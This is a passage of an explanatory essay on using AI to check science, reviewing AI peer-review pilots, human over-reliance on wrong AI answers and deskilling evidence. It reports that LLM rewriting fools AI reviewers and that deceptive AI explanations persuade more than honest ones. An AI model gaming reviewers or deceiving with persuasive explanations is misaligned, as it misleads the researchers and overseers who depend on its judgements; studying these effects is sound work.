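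The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers then revised 26.6 percent of them, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But these reviews came from people who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical benefit was probably smaller. Reviews in the feedback group, including those that didn't change, grew by an average of only 14 words more than those in the control group. Authors' replies were 6 percent longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3 percent for papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

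The trial is strong evidence that AI can prompt some reviewers to write more clearly. It provides little evidence about catching errors, because the system didn't look for errors in the papers and rarely pointed out a reviewer's misunderstanding. Revising a review also takes time, so the trial did nothing to relieve the shortage of reviewers.

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote a clearly labelled AI review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. The system examined each paper in several stages and could run code and search the web. The AI reviews included no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

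In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and senior committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' biggest advantage was in identifying technical errors, where they scored 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale. But respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and put too much weight on minor issues. Among the reviewers and committee members, 47 percent said the AI had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent said it had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

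Authors can also use AI feedback before they submit. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes a Google tool that commented on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline, usually within half an hour. In a survey with 869 responses, 35 percent of respondents whose papers contained theory said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 percent of those with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments. These figures are self-reported, and the people who ran the programme wrote the paper. Still, giving authors the feedback before submission makes sense, because they know the paper best and can refute false alarms fastest, and a corrected paper saves the reviewers work.

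None of these pilots measured whether the conference ended up accepting fewer false results. NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that compares reviewers working without AI, with an open-ended AI assistant, and with a more structured one. Senior committee members will judge the reviews without knowing which method produced them. Planting known errors in some of the papers, with the authors' consent, would show directly whether the assistants help people catch them.

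### AI reviewers are easy to fool

Ananya (2026) wrote in the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI might ease the crisis in peer review but has problems of its own. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured one of these problems by having an LLM rewrite 60 conference submissions without adding any experiments. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the changes were stylistic, and many of the more substantial ones were interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

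An increase of 0.45 points is modest, but it could decide a borderline case. Human reviewers may also reward polished prose, and the test can't show which group is easier to fool because only AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers. Baumann and colleagues argue that AI is still the greater risk because the same rewriting raised scores from several AI models, while a trick that works on one human reviewer may not work on the next.

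They make a similar argument about bias and carelessness. Human reviewing is very inconsistent. In an experiment at NeurIPS, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. But when people make different mistakes, averaging their opinions removes some of the error. AI reviewers agree with each other much more than with people. The correlation between two AI models' scores was 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores. As with the 15 models that voted on legal questions, more AI reviewers may therefore add little new information.

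Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper from ICLR 2026, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher AI score about 71 percent. This is weak evidence that human reviewers are better judges of science, because the people who made the decisions had read the same reviews and may have ignored the ones that looked AI-written.

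The AI reviewers in the rewriting test were also fairly simple. A more elaborate system like AAAI's might be harder to fool, but a conference should test that before letting AI scores influence its decisions. Banning AI from reviews is difficult too. ICML 2026 desk-rejected 497 papers after finding that about 1 percent of its reviews broke a no-AI rule the reviewers had agreed to.

### Which checks to hand over

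AI can safely take over a check when an ordinary program can settle it. A program can look up whether each reference exists, run the code to see whether it produces the reported numbers, and add up the columns of a table. An LLM can find the references or write the program, but its blind spots matter much less when an ordinary program decides the result. Lean is reliable for the same reason. These checks are narrow, though. A real reference may not support the claim, and Kong and colleagues warn that code can run perfectly while carrying out the wrong method.

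It makes sense to let AI search for mistakes in derivations and statistical calculations and have a person confirm them. GPT-5's flags were usually right, and each one pointed to a specific place in the paper. But since it missed 40 percent of the planted mistakes, a person should still read the most important steps even if the AI finds nothing wrong.

People still need to judge whether the question is worth asking, whether the method can answer it and whether the results support the claim. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 flaws in published papers and ran the AAAI system on them. It found 76 percent of the flaws in correctness but only 45 percent of those in significance, or how much a paper contributes. Survey respondents also complained most often that it judged novelty and importance poorly. Similarly, the AI reviewer used by the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested listed fatal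 flaws alongside minor ones, and AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* had a narrower range.

This evidence shows that AI is weak at such judgements, but it doesn't show that people are good at them, because Biswas and colleagues did not give human reviewers the same flawed papers. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that people would have missed many of the flaws too. For now, the best reason to keep people in charge of these questions is that they tend to make different mistakes from the AI and from each other.

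The division of work will probably change. AI found only 26 percent of the flaws in significance with a single prompt but 45 percent when it worked in stages, and newer models may do better still. Researchers can also turn some judgements into simple comparisons. For example, if they register in advance what a clinical trial will measure, a program can check whether the paper reports the same thing.

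But AI checking could also become less reliable as authors learn what the checkers accept and as the models' remaining errors become more alike. Counting flags won't reveal this, because a missed error doesn't produce one. The company with the contracts could find out by having someone read 100 summaries the checker approved. On average, that person would find two or three mistakes with the independent checker, and six or seven with the one that shares the writer's blind spots.

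## Whether people notice when AI is wrong

The company with the contracts can find its hidden errors only if the person rereading the summaries can tell when one is wrong. Journal editors, referees, curl's maintainers and anyone who has to confirm what an AI checker flags need the same ability. Researchers have tested it by comparing people given a wrong answer by an AI with people who had no AI.

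### Consultants with a convincing wrong answer

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his co-authors gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short overview of how to use it. Graders scored most of the tasks for qualities such as creativity, analysis and persuasive writing, and the consultants with AI did better on those tasks.

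The researchers also wanted a task on which the AI would fail. In One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, co-author Ethan Mollick explained that such a task was hard to design because the AI was so capable. They chose a problem where its blind spots would lead it to a wrong but convincing answer. The consultants received interview comments and financial data, and had to write a memo giving a recommendation and their reasons.

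Without AI, 84 percent of the consultants got the problem right. MIT Sloan reports that the share was 13 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4 and 24 points lower among those who also received the overview. The overview didn't keep them from getting the problem wrong, and it may have led them to use the AI more.

Dell'Acqua's explanation was that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. The accuracy figures fit this, but they would look the same if the consultants had read the AI's argument carefully and found it persuasive. Either way, those who followed the AI relied on it too much, since most consultants could solve the problem without help. But 60 to 70 percent of those with AI still got it right. Because the researchers chose the task so that one particular model would fail, we can't infer from the result how often AI misleads consultants in their ordinary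 work.

### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, directly controlled the AI's mistakes on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much does the pen cost? The answer is 10 cents, but many people first think of 20 cents, which would make the notebook $2.20 and the total $2.40.

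In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each answered seven puzzles. 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation. People with access to ChatGPT consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

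Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where the person still thinks about the result.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles people got right. The figures for right and wrong AI answers include puzzles where people could have consulted the AI but didn't. The last column covers only the cases where they consulted it.

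| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Wrong AI answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 79.8 |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 80.0 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 57.7 |

The 80 percent figure overstates the AI's effect, because many of these people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. In the first experiment, wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If they affected only the people who asked for them, which happened on about 53 percent of those puzzles, the AI led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have gotten right in about 27 percent of the cases where they saw its wrong answer. In most of the other cases, it confirmed a mistake the person would have made alone. This is still a problem for using people as checkers, because a checker has to reject wrong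 answers, including ones they would have given themselves.

People with AI were also more confident in the first experiment, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately, and they were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. A manager who asks colleagues how sure they are may therefore learn very little about whether the AI misled them.

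*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit uncertainty when given AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate. A reviewer who adopts the AI's certainty instead of admitting to being unsure probably won't ask someone else to look at a manuscript.

### Deadlines, rewards and feedback

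Many people who check AI output are in a hurry, so in their second experiment Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Each person had to solve one puzzle without AI, and accuracy on it was 33 percent with the time limit and 47 percent without. But people followed wrong AI answers about equally often, 72 percent of the time with the limit and 75 percent without, perhaps because they already accepted most of what the AI told them.

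The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested a way to make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they were correct. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20 percent in the other group. They also followed right AI answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

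This is encouraging, but the reward and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles without AI. With a wrong AI answer available, the rewarded group scored 18.7 points lower than it did unaided, while the unrewarded group scored 11.7 points lower. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reward and feedback made wrong AI answers less harmful. Overall, the rewarded group got 63.3 percent of the puzzles right with AI available and 64.2 percent without it, so an AI that was wrong half the time did not help them. The unrewarded group did benefit, getting 49.6 percent right with AI and 42.4 percent without it, because their own answers were worse.

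Shaw and Nave didn't test the reward and the feedback separately, so we can't tell which one helped. The feedback may have helped a lot, since people could discover within a few puzzles that the chatbot was unreliable. But a doctor or engineer may wait months to learn whether an AI's advice was right.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, got more puzzles right when the AI was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that, of the traits measured, low need for cognition was most clearly linked to being open to persuasion.

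These puzzles had small stakes, and the participants were not experts checking work in their own field. Each puzzle also has a tempting wrong answer, which the AI gave every time it was wrong. Many real AI errors are less tempting, but others, like the invented lemmas in First Proof, are probably harder to spot.

### When a person and an AI do better together

A single experiment may have an unusual task or an unusually bad AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together.

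Hedges' g allows comparison across different tasks by dividing the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beat about 74 percent of those without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23.

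It's tempting to read the second result as more evidence of over-reliance, but over-reliance can't produce it when the AI is the stronger partner. Someone who accepted every answer would be exactly as accurate as the AI. In general,

joint accuracy = AI's accuracy − right answers spoiled + wrong answers corrected

In one of the experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. So for every 100 reviews, people rejected four more correct AI answers than incorrect ones. In a bird identification task with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 pictures.

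In general, the combination of person and AI beat both when the person was better than the AI, with a g of 0.46 compared with the person alone, but fell short of the AI by a g of 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust their own judgement. That seems right, and it is reassuring for an expert who checks a weak assistant, but much less so for someone who checks an AI that is better at the job than they are.

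The pattern has held so far with LLMs. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the direction matches the 2024 analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

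The experiments may also be unfair to people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. It also found tentative evidence that people and AI did better together in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Those studies may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what Shaw and Nave saw when they added feedback.

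### What people report about their own checking

Workers can choose which tasks to give an AI and how closely to check the result, which laboratory participants mostly can't. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Respondents also described their thinking shifting towards verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their work, and overseeing the task.

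Confidence in AI may make people careless, but there are other possible explanations. People are also likely to feel confident about easy tasks that need little thought, such as rewording an email. Not checking could also cause confidence, since somebody who never checks will find few mistakes. And people may not remember accurately how hard they thought. Asking more people the same questions would not separate these explanations. An experiment could, by changing how much people trust the AI, for example by showing a random half of them a list of its recent mistakes, and then counting how many planted errors they catch.

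Scientists say they do spend time checking AI's output. Achim cites a 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues in which 46 percent of the scientists who said AI saved them time reported spending more than a quarter of that time on checks. For someone who saves eight hours a week, that is more than two hours. The other 54 percent spend a quarter or less, perhaps because they are careless or because they use AI for work that is easy to check.

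Hours spent checking are also a poor measure of how good the checks are. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted researchers' accounts of how they checked AI-written code. In 52.8 percent of them, the researcher ran the code to see whether it produced an error message. Only 19.4 percent mentioned reading the code, and 7.5 percent mentioned comparing the output with a known result. Running the code is a sensible first step, but a program that calculates the wrong average will usually run without an error message. Some researchers may have done more than they wrote down, so the true shares could be higher.

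### Why wrong answers get through

People tend to treat fluent text as a sign of competence, a shortcut that works badly for AI-written proofs and papers. Explanations can make this worse. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged news headlines or trivia statements. An AI labelled each one true or false, with or without a reason. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, while in the 2026 analysis they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. In the re-examination of the 2024 papers, explanations were associated with better joint results when people also received feedback and worse ones when they didn't. One plausible reading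 is that an explanation makes advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, which helps if the AI is usually right or if people can find out when it isn't.

Anchoring, the tendency of a first number or answer to pull later judgements towards it, is another likely reason. Suppose an engineer asks an AI how much steel a footbridge needs, and it says 40 tonnes. If her own calculation would have given 60, she might look for reasons why 40 could be enough and settle on 45. Writing down her own estimate first would at least show her the disagreement. Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the chatbot before or after thinking about a puzzle, so the results don't separate anchoring from simple trust.

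People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have long known this from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. This is partly because warning signs become less informative. Suppose 40 percent of an AI's wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones look slightly odd to the person checking them. If the AI gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, 80 wrong answers and 40 right ones will look odd, so two in three odd-looking answers will be wrong. If it gets only ten wrong, four wrong answers and about 50 right ones will look odd, so fewer than one in ten odd-looking answers will be wrong.

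The AI checker in the contracts example also raised mostly false alarms once errors were rare, but it kept flagging the same share of bad summaries. A person who has looked up 50 odd-looking answers and found nearly all of them correct will probably stop checking. This may be reasonable for them, because each check takes as long as before and rarely finds an error.

### Whether better AI hides its remaining errors

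As AI becomes more accurate, its remaining errors could become harder to catch, even if people stay as careful as ever, because obvious errors may well disappear first. Suppose an AI makes 15 obvious mistakes and five subtle ones in 1,000 answers, and a checker catches all the obvious ones and one of the subtle ones. A new version makes only the five subtle mistakes. The share she catches falls from 80 to 20 percent, although she is doing the same work. Four mistakes get through either way, so the better AI saves her some corrections but does not make the final result more accurate.

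Another experiment by Dell'Acqua, this time with recruiters, provides the most direct evidence that people become less careful. According to One Useful Thing, recruiters who used high-quality AI became lazy, careless and less skilled in their own judgement. Whether such habits weaken a person's abilities over months is a separate question. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when the AI was better at the task than the people, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because people in those experiments also rejected right answers.

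Rarity can't explain why people missed errors in Shaw and Nave's study, because the AI was wrong about half the time and people still followed four out of five of the wrong answers they saw. A better AI could hardly make these people much worse at catching errors, since the share they miss can only rise from 80 to 100 percent. If the AI's error rate fell from 50 to 5 percent and people followed every wrong answer, they would accept 5 wrong answers per 100 instead of 40.

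A falling error rate is more dangerous for people who start out as good checkers. If 10 percent of an AI's answers are wrong, an expert who catches 95 percent of errors will miss five of the 100 errors in 1,000 answers. If the AI improves until only 2 percent are wrong, but she relaxes and catches only half, she will miss ten of the 20 errors. The number of accepted errors rises whenever the share that people miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example, the error rate fell to a fifth, but the share she missed rose tenfold, from 5 to 50 percent.

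On average, better AI seems to help more than it harms. In the 2024 analysis, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were, with a g of 0.74 over working alone, and the 2026 analysis found the same pattern. But those averages measure the quality of the final answers, not the share of AI errors people caught, and most of the experiments did not involve experts guarding against rare, serious mistakes. To test the effect of rarity, researchers could give two groups of experts 200 AI answers each, with the same two errors in both sets and 38 more errors in only one. If the group with 40 errors caught the two shared errors more often, that would show that rarity makes errors harder to catch. The study would need several hundred experts, because each would provide only two useful observations.

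## Whether reliance on AI weakens the skill of checking

People who miss an AI's mistake in one sitting may have been tired or careless, and could do better the next day. It would be more serious if months of relying on AI made them worse at spotting mistakes, however hard they tried.

Engineers worried about this long before LLMs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. Emergencies require more skill than routine operation, but the operator has had less practice than before the automation.

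Bainbridge thought that knowledge would fade as well as manual skill. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that they were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. She also argued that if a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly judge whether those decisions are right.

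Her argument gives good reason to look for a loss of skill among people who use LLMs, but it doesn't show that one has happened. A referee reading an AI's proof has days to think, unlike an operator in an emergency, and reading it is practice. People who worry about AI and skill also tend to treat three claims as one, though the evidence for each is very different: that people think less while they use AI, that they learn less from the work, and that experts lose abilities they already had.

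### Thinking less during the task

Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned participants to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it reported afterwards that they had used less mental effort, attention and deep thinking during the task. This result is plausible, since people use tools to save effort. It doesn't show that they lose the ability to work without the tool, because a questionnaire about effort doesn't measure that ability.

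A much more famous study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), claimed to have found a lasting effect. In this preprint from the MIT Media Lab, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's brain activity with EEG, which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with neither. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched, so that those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and those who had written alone used ChatGPT.

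Kosmyna and colleagues found that the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Those who later wrote without ChatGPT did not fully catch up. The researchers called the problem "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praised the data but disputed much of the interpretation. They calculated that the study needed about 159 people. It ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how it corrected for them, which makes the false positives that Ioannidis described more likely. In one frequency band, the count of significant connections favoured the ChatGPT group. The preprint also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted better in the fourth session.

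They also point out that weaker connectivity may reflect a different strategy or lower motivation. The search engine users could quote their essays about as well as the people with no tool, so using a tool did not in itself harm recall. People would understandably have trouble quoting sentences a chatbot wrote for them. By the fourth session, people who had written three essays with ChatGPT had practiced writing alone less than people who had already done it three times. Even if the fourth-session result is right, missed practice would explain it without any damage to the brain. The study is very weak evidence that AI makes people less capable.

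### Learning less from practice

The second claim has much better support. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help.

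The researchers randomly varied what pupils could use during practice. One group had only books and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. A third had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions to give hints rather than answers. Its instructions also contained the correct solutions and the mistakes teachers expected pupils to make. The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from the trial's estimates.

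| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice but 17 percent lower in the exam. The exam loss was 5.4 points, though the true figure could plausibly lie between about 1 and 10. Pupils with the tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as those without AI, but learned no more. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly misjudged how much each group had learned.

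Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it this repeatedly, it was right only 51 percent of the time. If its mistakes had taught pupils the wrong methods, the pupils should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for mistakes in reasoning and only a weak sign for mistakes in arithmetic. The pupils did not think they had learned any less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not.

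The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial is weak evidence of what pupils would remember a month later. It also can't separate the benefit of hints from that of correct solutions, because the tutor had both and nothing else in the trial had either. But its main result is convincing, because assignment was random and everyone took the same exam.

AI help can also improve learning. In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found learning gains of 17 percent with hints from ChatGPT and 1.85 percent with no help. Gains with hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from those with ChatGPT's. This comparison favors AI more than the Turkish one, because the Turkish pupils without AI had their textbooks, but both experiments suggest that hints harm learning much less than answers do.

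### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examined skills closer to checking AI than the mathematics the Turkish pupils were learning. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, explaining what code does and understanding concepts. The quiz did not include writing code because Shen and Tamkin thought the other three abilities mattered more for supervising AI.

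The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz. Anthropic, where the study took place, reports 67 percent for the group without AI, though the reported gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz implies about 65 percent. A typical programmer without AI scored higher than roughly three quarters of those with it. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them on their own.

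The group without AI took little extra time to learn this, finishing in about 25 minutes compared with about 23 for the AI group. That difference could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
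|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

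The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the first three averaged 33 percent. The better learners were no slower, at about 23 minutes compared with 24. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Programmers who already understand more may ask better questions and also score higher. Researchers would have to assign the approach at random to find out whether it makes the difference.

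The result is otherwise fairly solid for such a small study. Shen and Tamkin registered their plan in advance, and a pilot with 20 people found an even larger gap. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm. The main weakness is that the quiz came minutes after the tasks. Telling participants to work as fast as possible may also have encouraged them to let the AI do the work, though many real jobs also push people to work fast.

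### Longer and larger studies

Most research published since then has similar findings, but the larger studies did not randomly assign participants. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was unavailable. They may have asked because they were already struggling, so the help may not have caused all of the decline.

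*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users on the rosters of elite contests showed no such link, and some whose records shifted further towards those signs did better in contests that ban AI. The study suggests that elite contests select for people who use AI to practise more rather than to replace practice. The elite users may also just be more talented or determined.

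The longest record comes from an online tutoring system. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, reports that researchers analysed 3.2 million interactions over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent far less time on problems that AI could easily answer and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The pandemic also disrupted learning in that decade, so the finding is persuasive only if students showed no similar decline on problems that AI handles badly.

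In other studies, people neither gained nor lost lasting skill from using AI. Shen and Tamkin cite one in which AI improved people's writing at work but made no difference to the next task they did alone, and another in which consultants could do data science with AI but not without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that unaided ability is usually flat or lower after AI help, and that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while companies' usage records cover millions but show only what people produced with the AI.

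Most of these results also come from older models, though newer ones wouldn't necessarily change them. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT versions, perhaps because the coursework rarely needed the stronger one. A chatbot that is always right would remove the risk of learning a wrong method, but students would be even more tempted to rely on it.

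### Doctors with decades of experience

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

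In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points is statistically significant, and patients can die when adenomas are missed.

Other changes that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the drop remained. But they had no record of how long each examination took, and for more than a third of the patients they didn't know why the doctor had ordered it.

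Regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern. The clinics with the highest detection rates in the autumn saw the largest drops, as we would expect if they had been lucky. But regression doesn't explain as well why all four clinics declined.

The results with AI switched on are also puzzling, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, a lower rate than they had reached without AI in the autumn. Trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Something else, such as different patients or less time for each one, probably lowered the rate both with and without AI that winter. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had got worse and the AI only partly made up for it. A comparison with clinics that had no AI during the same months could have separated these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

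Even if AI did cause the drop, such experienced doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months, when they were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. They may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and stopped searching as hard, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect. Patients would suffer either way, but attention may return within days of switching the AI off, while a lost skill could take months to rebuild. Deskilling among experts remains plausible but unproven, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a later colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring.

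If experts mostly keep their skills while beginners learn less, the damage will appear slowly, as Bainbridge expected. Suppose a firm has ten code reviewers who each catch 80 percent of mistakes. Every year one retires, and the firm hires someone who trained with AI and catches 60 percent. After a year the team misses 22 of every 100 mistakes instead of 20, a change nobody would notice. After ten years it misses 40. If by then the AI that writes the code makes 50 mistakes where it used to make 100, the team misses 20 of them, as many as at the start.

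### Believing that one understands

Researchers who know they don't understand a result can ask a colleague. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three illusions that could keep researchers who use AI from noticing what they don't understand. They may mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. They may think they are exploring every possible explanation when they are exploring only those the AI can test. And they may assume that the AI has no point of view, although it gets one from its training data and the people who built it.

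The second illusion affects whole fields. The magazine Huxley, in its summary of the argument, gives the example of using AI in place of people to study human behaviour. A model trained on text can imitate answers to a questionnaire, but it can't show how hunger changes a person's patience. If journals fill up with studies of simulated people, psychologists may stop studying hunger even though nobody decided it was unimportant. Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture and warn of a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

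This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the evidence for it is mixed. The Turkish pupils did overestimate what they had learned. But in Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers with AI rated their own learning lower than those without it did, so at least some of them knew what they had missed. Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers cover a narrower range of topics, which fits the worry about monocultures but doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. The danger is probably greatest where researchers get no evidence that they are wrong. A chemist who misunderstands a reaction will find out when it fails, but someone whose data, analysis and review all come from similar models may not discover the mistake.

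### Which skills people can afford to lose

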